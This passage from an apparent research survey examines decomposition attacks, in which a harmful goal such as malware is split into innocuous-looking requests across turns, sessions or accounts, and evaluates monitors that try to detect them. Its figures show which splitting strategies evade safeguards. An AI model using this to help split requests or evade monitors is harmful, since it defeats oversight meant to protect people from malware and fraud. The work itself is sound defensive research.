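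| 5 | Show nothing to the person using the computer | 3 | 4.25 | Refuses |

A monitor that looked at each message alone would have restricted the answer at turn 5 but would not have refused any request. When the monitor also sees the earlier messages, it restricts the answer even to the ordinary bug fix at turn 4.

An administrator building a remote support tool could send the same first four messages and get the same scores. The fifth message might also be the same, because companies often want such tools to run without interrupting staff. If the administrator instead asked for a notice to appear whenever a technician connects, that message alone would have a risk of 1, but the score would stay at 3.0 because the monitor had not yet re-evaluated the history. The score could fall to 1.0 at the next turn if the monitor cleared the earlier suspicion.

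A refusal at turn 5 would be harder to recover from, because once THRD refuses a message, it refuses every later message in that conversation. The administrator would lose the session without a chance to explain. Ma, Xu and colleagues chose this rule to stop attackers from repeatedly rewording a request, and they accept that it sometimes shuts out a legitimate user. If the two sessions are identical, the service would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the account's earlier work, to tell these users apart.

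## Monitoring an account over time

The administrator and the attacker in the last example may have different account histories. The administrator may have worked on support software for months, while the attacker may have asked for a keylogger the week before and been refused. An account-level monitor can use this history if the service has kept it and can attribute it to one user.

### Joining evidence from separate sessions

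Splitting a task changes both its wording and how much of it the model sees, and DecompBench did not separate the two effects. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated them by giving nine models the same subtasks in three ways: all in one message, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a new session. An attack succeeded if the combined answers met at least half of a checklist for the harmful goal. The average success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26.0% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Hiding the history seems to matter even when the wording stays the same, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little difference. The goals were a phishing kit and a simple incendiary device, so the percentages do not carry over to malware.

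A service can restore the missing history in five steps:

1. It attributes each request to an account.
2. It scores the request, and perhaps the answer, for signs of misuse.
3. It stores the evidence that seems most likely to matter later.
4. It judges the stored evidence together, either after every request or when a new item raises suspicion.
5. It updates the account's status, for example from normal to closer monitoring or human review.

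The hardest part of monitoring an account over time is storing the right evidence. Suppose someone asks in March for code that reads keystrokes and in May for code that sends files to a server. The March request looks ordinary when the service has to decide whether to keep it. If the service discards it, the May request will look ordinary too, because the service will have no record of the earlier one to connect it with.

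The service can then treat the account differently based on its status, without necessarily closing it. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic page, explains that the company tracks rule violations by user and by customer, and that reaching a set threshold triggers automated action or human review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions the narrower measure of disabling the computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse.

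### Choosing what to keep

The simplest record is a window of the user's latest requests. Brown and colleagues (2025) assumed that a monitor could read about 30 requests at once. A programmer who sends 60 requests a day would fill that window in half a day, pushing out the previous day's requests. Current models can read much longer histories, but a longer window costs more to judge and contains more unrelated work.

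Brown and colleagues' alternative is to store the requests with the highest individual suspicion scores, however old they are. This works if an attacker's requests look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones, which may not be true of requests for malware components. An attacker's request for code to encrypt a folder may score no higher than the same request from a developer of backup software, so the store could drop it. If the scores were no better than chance, a store of 30 requests would keep any given request from a history of 400 only 7.5% of the time.

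A service could instead look for earlier requests related to the new one. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise requests that serve the same purpose even when they share few words. Questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, for example, may all concern one robot. For each new request, the system retrieves the closest earlier ones, and a second model judges them together.

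With Qwen3-8B as the judge, recall on harmful tasks rose from 52.1% with one retrieved request to 74.1% with five, at a precision of about 91%. Recall was 76.8% when the researchers supplied five requests they knew belonged to the same task, so retrieval came close to the best this judge could do.

Retrieval became less reliable when the stored requests included close matches with other purposes. Liao and colleagues searched a pool of 50,000 real user requests, and the top result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. After they added five similar requests with different purposes for every search, that share fell to 77.2%. A programmer's history may contain many close matches, because different projects often need similar code.

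Isak and Dressman's own system, Magnet, keeps a list of what the user has obtained. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which functions on a predefined list they contain. If *vⱼ* is the set of functions from session *j*, the account's inventory is

*V = v₁ ∪ v₂ ∪ … ∪ vₙ*

Experts specify in advance which functions each kind of attack needs, and the monitor flags an account when its inventory contains a large enough share of them. This gives a reviewer a clear reason for the flag, such as "four of the five functions needed". But the monitor cannot detect an attack that the experts have not described.

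Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 scenarios.

| What the monitor judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The account's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| The inventory of functions | About 95%, calculated from the published F1 score | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement came from combining sessions. The three-point difference in recall between the store and the inventory could be due to chance. In a separate test, repeated messages filled the store and its recall fell from 59% to 43%. A service should therefore remove duplicates before choosing what to keep, as the 2026 system by Brown and colleagues does.

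Precision may be lower in real use. The harmless scenarios came from general ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. The researchers did not choose them to resemble the requests of, for example, a web developer who legitimately needs a login page and code that sends email, which are also parts of a phishing kit.

An inventory that keeps every entry indefinitely will also accumulate false evidence against long-standing customers. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each month of needing each of four functions, independently of the others. The chance of needing all four in one month is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, but the chance of needing each at least once over two years is (1 − 0.9²⁴)⁴, or about 72%. A service could reduce this problem by letting old entries expire, or by counting functions together only when they appear to belong to the same program.

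### Anthropic's layered summaries

Anthropic designed its hierarchical summarisation to detect harm that becomes visible only across many interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

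The system first has a model summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens, since a single interaction can run to hundreds of thousands. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effects outside the conversation. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that best support its conclusion.

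A human reviewer starts with the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The sample helps because a model that has reached the wrong conclusion may cite only the interactions that support it.

Anthropic staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the reports on whole accounts, but did not publish the results. The method flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a kind of harm that its instructions had not described. An inventory with a fixed list of functions would have missed this unless someone had added it to the list.

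The first summary, like a running summary of one conversation, may leave out a component that matters only later. The 98% figure is limited evidence against this, because the staff judged each summary only against its own interaction. Having each summary list the functions supplied, as an inventory does, would reduce the risk.

### The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

The most detailed test of stored requests is the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which Brown and colleagues built for their 2025 study. They wanted to measure both how much a guarded model helps an attacker and whether a monitor can notice. Existing tests were unsuitable because weak models could solve some of them, and strong models freely answered the questions in others. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

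The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful. They kept a question only if it passed three filters:

- Three strong models willing to answer it (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) all chose the same answer.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused it.
- Two weaker models answered it incorrectly in at least four of five runs.

According to the main text, the first filter reduced 4,800 candidates to 4,042, the second reduced them to 1,227, and 50 biology questions remained at the end. But the appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total. Either way, about 1% were kept. The researchers treated agreement among the three models as evidence that an answer was correct, so some of the official answers could be wrong.

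In the decomposition attack, a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into parts, sent them to the strong model and combined the answers. The table shows how often this produced the correct answer, compared with asking the strong model directly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
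| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting a malicious request into harmless ones helped most with the models that refused most often. The best of four jailbreaks succeeded only 18.7% of the time on GPT-5, but 88.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it worked better than splitting.

For a strong model that refuses nearly everything, the difference between the two columns is larger than the uplift. The difference is measured from the strong model's score on direct requests, which is near zero because refusals count as wrong answers. Uplift is measured from the score the weak model gets alone, and guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the weak model scores 25%, the uplift from GPT-5 is 25.6 percentage points, while the difference between the columns is 49.3. Uplift also depends on which model the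 attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5.

The results in this table come from 50 biology questions and from models that newer ones have since replaced. The cybersecurity results, in an appendix, use only 15 questions and show a smaller uplift, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly. Answering a multiple-choice question about malware is also very different from building a working program. The study is therefore more useful for its method and its comparison of detectors than as an estimate of how much AI helps someone make malware.

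### How well stored requests reveal a user's purpose

Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell the parts of their harmful questions from those of the original WMDP questions. They used Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, and Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. For the test with stored requests, they simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests and gave the detector the highest-scoring requests, up to 30. The table gives the AUC.

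| Detector | Without stored requests | With a user's stored requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, off the shelf | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard, trained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The off-the-shelf classifier did only a little better than chance on split questions. It did better on jailbreaks, with an AUC of 0.71, which rose to 0.89 after training. More evidence barely helped the trained Llama Guard but considerably improved the larger model's results. A service that stores a user's requests therefore also needs a model that can work out what they have in common.

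These results could make detection look easier than it is. GPT-4.1 rewrote the harmful questions, while the harmless ones came from the original WMDP, so a trained detector may have learned differences in style as well as purpose. The improvement from stored requests is also hard to interpret exactly, because the AUC for single prompts measures how well a detector ranks prompts, while the AUC for stored requests measures how well it ranks users.

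Detection weakened when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. The store worked better than the window because it could keep an old request that looked suspicious. Even so, when the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of the store's flags were correct. An appendix table mislabels the share of wrong flags, 81% to 87%, as the false-positive rate.

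### Signals beyond the text of a request

Earlier refusals can change how a user's later requests should be interpreted. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get past refusals among the kinds of misuse to monitor. In OpenAI's case of the Russian-speaking operator, ChatGPT refused to provide a keylogger before it supplied other components. A record of that refusal would have been a reason to examine those components more closely.

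The study by Liao and colleagues suggests how often split tasks leave such a trace. They divided 600 harmful goals into five neutral-looking questions each. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the questions and partly refused another 19.2%, an average of about one refusal per goal. Qwen3-32B fully or partly refused about 5%, or roughly one question for every four goals. Because most of GPT-5.2's refusals were partial, a service should record those too. The study does not report how often models refuse people who ask similar questions for legitimate reasons, so it can't show how much suspicion one refusal deserves.

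Other signals come from outside the conversation altogether, and the public evidence that providers use them is uneven.

| Signal | What it can add | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusals and violations | Shows what the user wanted before | Anthropic tracks violations by user and customer |
| Speed and duration of activity | Can reveal an automated operation | Anthropic cited sustained activity in the GTG-1002 case |
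| Account email address | May match an address used in an attack | OpenAI reported such a match to phishing messages |
| Code or servers from known attacks | Connects the account to a group that investigators already track | OpenAI matched code to malware that security companies were tracking |
| Verified identity or employer | May support a claim of authorised work | Anthropic verifies security teams for access to some models |
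| Payment and device details | May show who controls an account, or that someone else has taken it over | Proposed by researchers, who did not test them |

A match with known attack infrastructure is strong evidence because few programmers have reason to mention a server that criminals use. Security analysts are the main exception, since they often paste malware into a chat to ask how it works. The monitor should check whether the user is studying the material or extending it.

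Payment details reveal little about what a program is for, but they are more useful for checking whether several accounts belong to one person. Isak and Dressman propose using them this way, along with device data and internet addresses. Brown and colleagues add that stronger payment or identity checks would make disposable accounts more expensive. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity requirements also reduce access and privacy. For example, a student without a credit card may lose access to a coding assistant because of a check that a well-funded attacker can pass.

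### Where an account does not correspond to a person

Account-level monitoring works best when one person uses one account, because innocent requests accumulate much faster on a shared business account. In the earlier example, each developer had a 10% chance of needing each of four functions in a month. If 50 such developers share a company account, the chance that together they request all four in a month is (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁴, or about 98%. An inventory would flag nearly every such company but almost no developers with their own accounts.

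Raising the threshold for large customers would reduce these false positives, but it would also make it easier for an attacker inside a large company to avoid detection. Keeping a separate history for each employee or project would be better, provided the customer supplies an identifier for each. A monitor could still combine histories that concern the same repository.

Resellers create a similar problem, since thousands of unrelated buyers may appear to the provider as one large customer. The reseller may be the only one who knows which requests came from the same buyer. If the provider suspends the whole account, it cuts off all the reseller's other customers, and the attacker can move to another reseller, where they have no history.

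When an application is built on an API, its developer holds the account with the provider, while the people typing the requests have accounts with the application. Zhang and colleagues describe user authentication and access control as the application's responsibility, so its developer is often better placed than the provider to keep each user's history. The provider could ask the developer to send a stable code for each user, which need not reveal the person's name, but a malicious developer could invent the codes.

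Even when a provider knows who a customer is, it may have agreed not to retain the customer's data. It can still monitor each session as it runs, but it has no text from earlier sessions for comparison. If the agreement permits, it could keep a suspicion score or a list of functions. Otherwise, the customer has to do any account-level monitoring. Anyone judging whether a service detects decomposition attacks should therefore ask what share of its traffic these agreements cover.

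The person using an account can also change, as with the French-speaking activist's stolen API keys. If the monitor attributes the thief's requests to the owner, the owner may face restrictions for months. A sudden change in device, location or type of work is a reason to check for theft before adding the new activity to the account's existing record. When one person uses several accounts, the monitor has to link activity across them.

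### The privacy cost of keeping coding histories

Coding histories are unusually sensitive. Programmers paste in proprietary source code, error logs with customer data, and sometimes passwords. Their requests can also reveal unreleased products or unfixed security flaws. A store of these histories would be valuable to the attackers the monitor is meant to stop.

Liao and colleagues point out that AI companies already keep some past conversations so that their models can remember users. This makes account-level monitoring technically realistic, but a user who wants an assistant to remember a preferred programming language has not necessarily agreed to searches for misuse. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a real deployment would have to solve. They also warn that a monitor may retrieve unrelated old requests and combine them into what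 looks like a harmful plan. Such mistakes harm users who did nothing suspicious, and a longer history creates more opportunities for them.

Keeping less text reduces the exposure but also reduces what a reviewer can check.

| What the service keeps | What a reviewer can check | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All the requests and answers | Source code, passwords and plans |
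| Most suspicious requests | Those requests, without the work around them | A small but probably sensitive part of the history |
| Summaries | The description, and the originals while they exist | What the user was working on, and why |
| List of functions | Only which functions a model marked | The kinds of code the user obtained |

A list of 200 functions needs only 200 yes-or-no entries, or 25 bytes, per account. But if the model mistakenly marks a text expander as a keylogger and the service has deleted the code, neither the user nor a reviewer can correct the record. The service also can't search old sessions for a function it adds to the list later.

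Storing requests as lists of numbers, as Liao and colleagues' retrieval system does to compare them, is also only a partial solution. Zhang and colleagues say that a service should monitor for leaks, including data reconstructed from such lists. Their judging model also needs the original text of the requests it compares.

As a compromise, a service could give each kind of evidence its own time limit. It might delete ordinary text after a month, keep the list of functions for a year, and keep the text that triggered a flag until a reviewer has decided the case. An attacker who waited more than a month between requests could still leave a visible pattern in the list, though a reviewer would have to wait for new activity to confirm it. Removing passwords and access keys before storage would reduce the damage from a leak with little effect on detection, since monitoring rarely requires their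 actual values.

Limiting who can read the evidence matters as much as limiting what the service stores. Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic applies the same access controls to summaries as to the original conversations, which is sensible because a summary can expose a confidential project more clearly than a hundred pages of code. Anthropic also uses the summaries to direct reviewers to potentially harmful accounts, since having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and would be impractical at its scale.

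To find the attackers its monitor misses, a provider also has to check a random sample of unflagged accounts, which means reading some innocent people's work. The provider could limit the intrusion by removing names and passwords before the review, and by giving reviewers a summary first and showing them the original code only if the summary leaves a specific doubt.

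## Linking requests across accounts, and the limit of doing so

One operator can control thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that gave AI companies access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts so the companies could train their own models on its answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026), and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. SecurityBrief UK adds that the network mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to detect. Anthropic says it has built systems that recognise coordinated activity across accounts.

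Copying a model takes a huge number of requests with a common pattern, but someone who wants the parts of one malicious program may need only a handful, so a service has much less to link. If each request comes from a different account, the service has to look for a connection in the requests themselves.

### How an online monitor groups sessions

In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while requests arrive, which is what "online" means here. It handles each request in five steps:

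1. A standard monitor reads the request together with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster, a group of related sessions from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
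4. The cluster stores the request and its score, and drops duplicates.
5. If there is enough evidence, a second monitor reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier items in the cluster and decides whether to allow it. Otherwise the service answers normally.

Let *eₜ* be the new request's embedding and *cⱼ* the average of cluster *j*. The system finds the cluster with the largest product ⟨*eₜ*, *cⱼ*⟩ and opens a new cluster if that product is below a set threshold.

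The fifth step is triggered if the request is suspicious on its own, though not enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has built up evidence from several sessions. The system checks for the second case by adding the cluster's *k* highest scores. Suppose *k* is 3, each of the three items must score at least 0.3, and the sum must exceed 1.2. If three sessions from different accounts score 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, the sum is 1.35, so the second monitor reviews them. A service that refused only at 0.8 would have allowed all three.

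The second monitor is instructed to give more weight to signs of misuse that recur across sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities. In the experiments, both monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the second had more evidence to work with but was not more capable.

Clusters keep the system fast by reducing the number of comparisons. If a million earlier sessions form 10,000 clusters, each new request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the sessions from scratch after every request would take far longer, because that work grows with the square of the number of sessions.

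### What the online monitor caught

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had a weaker model divide security exercises among GPT-5.2 agents working in separate sessions. The weaker model solved none of ten hard exercises alone and about 37% with the agents' help. A standard monitor nearly always caught earlier attacks that stayed in one conversation, but caught this divided attack only about a fifth of the time.

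The researchers then hid the attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. At the larger ratio, they mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 benign ones. They ran 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. For comparison, they used a standard monitor that checked one conversation at a time.

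| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall (attack campaigns) | False-positive rate (benign conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Online monitor | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard monitor | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Online monitor | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard monitor | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online monitor, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard monitor, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

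The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the online monitor interrupted fewer than half as many benign conversations at the same recall. But 4.30% of 27,200 is still about 1,170 conversations, which is too many for this setting to be practical for a large service.

The online monitor also caught attacks earlier. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor, a reduction of about 32%. Some of this reduction comes from the online monitor's higher recall (85.0%, against 68.3% for the standard monitor), because the researchers scored each missed campaign as if it had been detected at its end. The paper describes the time to detection as a 99th-percentile figure in the text but a 90th-percentile figure in a caption.

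About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the second monitor. These delays probably fall disproportionately on people doing legitimate security work, since their requests are more likely to look suspicious and need the second review.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as benign traffic grows. In the table, the fall in recall is clearer than the narrowing of the gap, which is 6 to 12 percentage points at the smaller ratio and about 11 at the larger. The design suggests why more benign traffic would make detection harder. Suppose one benign session in 1,000 resembles the attack and looks moderately suspicious. There would be about three of these among 2,720 benign sessions and about 27 among 27,200. They can displace the attacker's sessions from the limited evidence sent to the second monitor,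 and their scores can add up to a false alarm. The service can raise its thresholds to compensate, but then it misses more attacks. A commercial service may have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, and the study does not show how the monitor would perform at such ratios.

The experiment also used competition-style exercises in place of real attacks. In these exercises, a participant typically breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers treated solving them as forbidden, while noting that a real service need not refuse them. The sessions in one attack often concerned the same file or program, which gives a clustering system something to match. Separate requests for file encryption and for network communication might have much less in common. The benign traffic was mostly ordinary software work and web tasks, so the monitor rarely had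 to distinguish an attacker from someone with a legitimate need for the same function.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related activity could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. They also found that ambiguous items stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made the system check several related clusters and rank stored items by how suspicious they were.

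In the exercise, the monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people reuse variants of the same attack under different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. This supports looking across accounts, although Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem.

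Evidence from outside this study is still thin. Even the October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues scores each conversation separately.

### TwinGate and traffic without account data

Brown and colleagues' system uses session identifiers to check whether evidence comes from more than one session. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the service has no reliable identifiers at all. Every request arrives in one anonymous stream, and the monitor has only its text. (The lead author also led the later study of decomposition across unlinkable identities.)

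TwinGate's main difficulty is that parts of one harmful plan may cover quite different subjects, so an ordinary embedding places them far apart. The researchers trained a second embedding model on harmful goals that other models had split into parts. Training pulled the parts of each goal together and pushed benign requests away from them. It also included the complete goal, which gave otherwise unrelated parts a common point to move towards. Training did not pull benign requests together, because grouping them tightly would have increased false alarms.

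For each request, TwinGate first uses an ordinary embedding to look for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. This prevents a popular harmless question from looking like part of a campaign just because many people ask it. If it finds no match, TwinGate compares the request with earlier ones using the second embedding, and blocks it if it is close enough to any of them. It then stores both embeddings and the decision.

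The first part of an attack gets through unless it matches something already stored, because TwinGate has nothing else to compare it with. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two matching requests instead of one delayed the average first block to request 3.40 and reduced recall from 77% to 73%.

On harmful goals that were absent from training, TwinGate caught more than 76% while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. A monitor that judged a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate nearly 100 times as high at similar recall. These rates are per request, so the false-positive rates are not comparable to that of Brown and colleagues, who count benign conversations.

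TwinGate is also fast, handling more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, with 99% of them taking under 300 milliseconds. One processor could hold about six million past requests before delays rose sharply. Merging similar entries reduced their number to a quarter of the number of requests with little loss of accuracy, which lowers the cost and the amount of retained data.

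These results are weak evidence about malware specifically, because the 8,681 harmful goals came from general safety benchmarks. The researchers sensibly used the same models to split both the harmful and the benign tasks, so TwinGate could not succeed merely by recognising those models' writing style. But they did not choose benign tasks that needed the same functions as the harmful ones, so TwinGate's false-positive rate on such tasks is unknown.

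### Similar requests do not reveal who receives the answers

Suppose three accounts request one function each, and the three functions together make a harmful program. One person might control all three accounts and combine the functions on a private computer, or three developers who have never met might each need one function. If the requests, their timing and the account records are the same in both cases, every monitor receives the same input and must make the same decisions.

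Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they share an account. An access coalition is the set of requests whose answers reach the same person or team. One attacker's requests may fall into several linkable groups, and a single group, such as the requests from a reseller's account, may come from many unrelated people.

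A monitor needs to know the access coalition, meaning which accounts' answers end up together, but that depends on what happens after the answers leave the service. More computation does not help, because a better embedding, a summary of the traffic and a check of the model's answers all derive from the same requests. They may identify each function more accurately, but they cannot show whether someone combines the answers on one computer. The service could still stop the attack by refusing everyone, but it would then refuse the three developers too.

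### The minimum cost of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues then calculate the best any monitor could do in this position. They assume it has the full history of requests, every link the service can make, unlimited computation and exact knowledge of which function each answer supplies. The only information it lacks is who receives the answers.

The calculation assumes that the attacker asks for each function once and must obtain all of them from the service. Each of the attacker's requests is mixed with matched benign requests for the same function, and the monitor has no evidence about which one is the attacker's. No benign request counts towards more than one function.

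Take a task whose functions are numbered *i*. There are *cᵢ* matched benign requests for function *i*, and the monitor blocks the attacker's request for it with probability *pᵢ*. Since all the requests for that function look alike, the monitor blocks an average of *cᵢpᵢ* benign ones. Let *d* be the smallest of the *cᵢ*, and *r* the probability that the monitor blocks at least one function the attacker needs. The expected number of benign requests blocked is then

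Σ *cᵢpᵢ* ≥ *d* Σ *pᵢ* ≥ *d r*

The first inequality holds because every *cᵢ* is at least *d*. The second holds because the chance of at least one block cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Now consider many tasks. Let *D* be the sum of their values of *d*, and *B* the expected number of matched benign requests blocked in total. If an attack on any task succeeds with probability at most *q*, the monitor must disrupt each task with probability at least 1 − *q*. Adding up the costs gives *B* ≥ *D*(1 − *q*), and therefore

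minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

A monitor can reach this minimum by choosing the function with the fewest benign requests in each task. It then decides at random, once for the whole campaign, either to block every request for the chosen functions, with probability *B*/*D*, or to block nothing.

For example, suppose a task needs functions A, B and C, which have 5, 3 and 10 matched benign requests respectively. To stop the attack for certain while turning away the fewest legitimate users, the service would refuse all requests for B, turning away three. If it can turn away at most 1.5 on average, the attack succeeds half the time.

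The paper's balanced case has 91 tasks that need 365 functions in total, with one matched benign request for each function. Every *d* is 1, so *D* is 91. If the service may block 1% of the 365 benign requests, *B* is 3.65 and attack success is at least 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. To reduce attack success to zero, the service must block 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.93%.

If several harmful tasks in real traffic need the same function, a service could disrupt them all by blocking that function, which would reduce the number of benign requests it blocks. It might also choose to disrupt only the tasks it can stop while blocking the fewest benign requests. Disrupting a quarter of the tasks blocked 2.23% of the 11,393 benign requests that Sun and colleagues collected, while disrupting all the tasks blocked 17.54%.

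### When benign users are recognisable

The bound assumes that nothing about an account helps to identify the attacker, but sometimes the pattern of benign use does. Suppose all the legitimate requests for a function come from a stable group that the service has seen before, while the attacker's request comes from a new group. For one function per task, the monitor can block the first request from any unfamiliar group and allow that group's later requests.

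With this arrangement, the ideal monitor reduced attack success to zero while denying about 0.80% of matched benign requests (91 of 11,393, or one for each task). When every benign user also appeared as a new, unconnected group, the monitor had to deny 17.54% of the benign requests (1,998) to reach zero attack success. The requests were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how well the service could recognise its legitimate users.

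This protection does not survive repeated attempts.

Even for a single attempt, the two results are extremes. Sun and colleagues also drew hundreds of random groupings between them. With a limit of 1% on matched benign requests, the median attack success was about 80%, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 36% and 91%. A provider cannot tell where its service falls in this range without knowing how legitimate users' requests group. The rule also burdens new customers, who have no history for the service to recognise.

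### The experiment with practical monitors

The researchers next tested monitors that had to infer everything from text. They started with 491 synthetic security programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment, and kept 262 that met their definition of a decomposition attack. Of these, 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every function. The researchers used some of the 91 to train the monitors and set thresholds, and reserved 21 for the main test.

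The limits on blocking were 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives results for one attempt per function.

| Monitor | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifies the words in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Compares requests with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
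| Keeps a list of functions inferred from the text | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Keeps an exact list of functions for all users together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knows who receives the answers | 0% | 0% |

Only the first and last rows meet the limits, and the last relies on information that no service has. Four other monitors, including versions of TwinGate and the online clustering monitor, met the limits by blocking almost nothing and stopped no attacks. On 23 tasks from families new to the monitors, every monitor that met the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

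The monitors' main problem was distinguishing the attackers' original requests from matched benign ones. After Sun and colleagues corrected an artefact in their test data, the scoring methods were close to chance at this. The running-summary monitor, for example, blocked 0.65% of attack requests and 0.64% of matched benign ones. Five of the eight methods did distinguish requests for the relevant functions from ordinary traffic, with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher.

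The poor results for TwinGate and the clustering monitor are weaker evidence about the original systems. The language-model monitors used a small two-billion-parameter model and received at most 400 characters of each request. TwinGate also received shortened text, but even after the researchers fixed this, it blocked nothing within the limits. The fifth row is stronger evidence because that monitor had exact information about the functions and did not depend on a language model. It still had to block more than a fifth of matched benign requests.

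The experiment cannot show how often real attackers are this hard to distinguish, because its most important assumption is that nothing in the text identifies them. The researchers ensured this by giving the attacker's role to different requests in turn, which is a fair way to test the theory. The success rates also use the abstract count, so they leave out integration.

### Why both sets of results can be true

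The gains Brown and colleagues found depend on related sessions sharing detectable features that most benign sessions lack. Sun and colleagues examine the case where benign users ask for the same functions and no such features remain. The choice of benign traffic therefore explains much of the disagreement. A monitor that can tell security exercises from routine software work may still be unable to tell a ransomware developer from the developer of a backup program.

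Real malware projects probably include both situations. An attacker who asks several accounts to repair the same unusual program leaves matching code in each, and clustering could find it. OpenAI linked the Korean-language operators' accounts even though each seemed to be used for one narrow job, so dividing work among accounts does not always prevent them from being linked. But an attacker who requests only common functions and combines them privately may leave no distinctive code to match.

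A service can partly estimate how well its monitor links accounts by testing it on groups that investigators have already connected through other evidence. It would hide that evidence from the monitor and measure how many of the connections the monitor finds from the requests alone. The result would still be too optimistic, because the test would leave out groups the service never discovered.

Cross-account monitoring may also cause a service to wrongly refuse a user an answer because strangers have asked suspicious questions on a similar subject. The service cannot easily explain that refusal without revealing something about those other users. It therefore seems better to treat a cluster of accounts linked only by similar text as a reason for closer review than as proof that they are working together.

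### What can supply the missing information

The bound applies to decisions based on requests and the links the service already has. A service can do better by obtaining other evidence or by limiting what people can do with the answers.

Reliably linking accounts addresses the problem most directly, because one person's accounts can then share one history. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person at most one basic credential and tying every AI agent to the person responsible for it. It also recommends using statistics to detect groups of fake accounts, as online marketplaces do, in case prevention fails. The proposal relies on checks such as official documents or verified telephone numbers, which the paper describes as hard to scale. Even perfect identification would not link two people who use their own accounts and combine the answers later.

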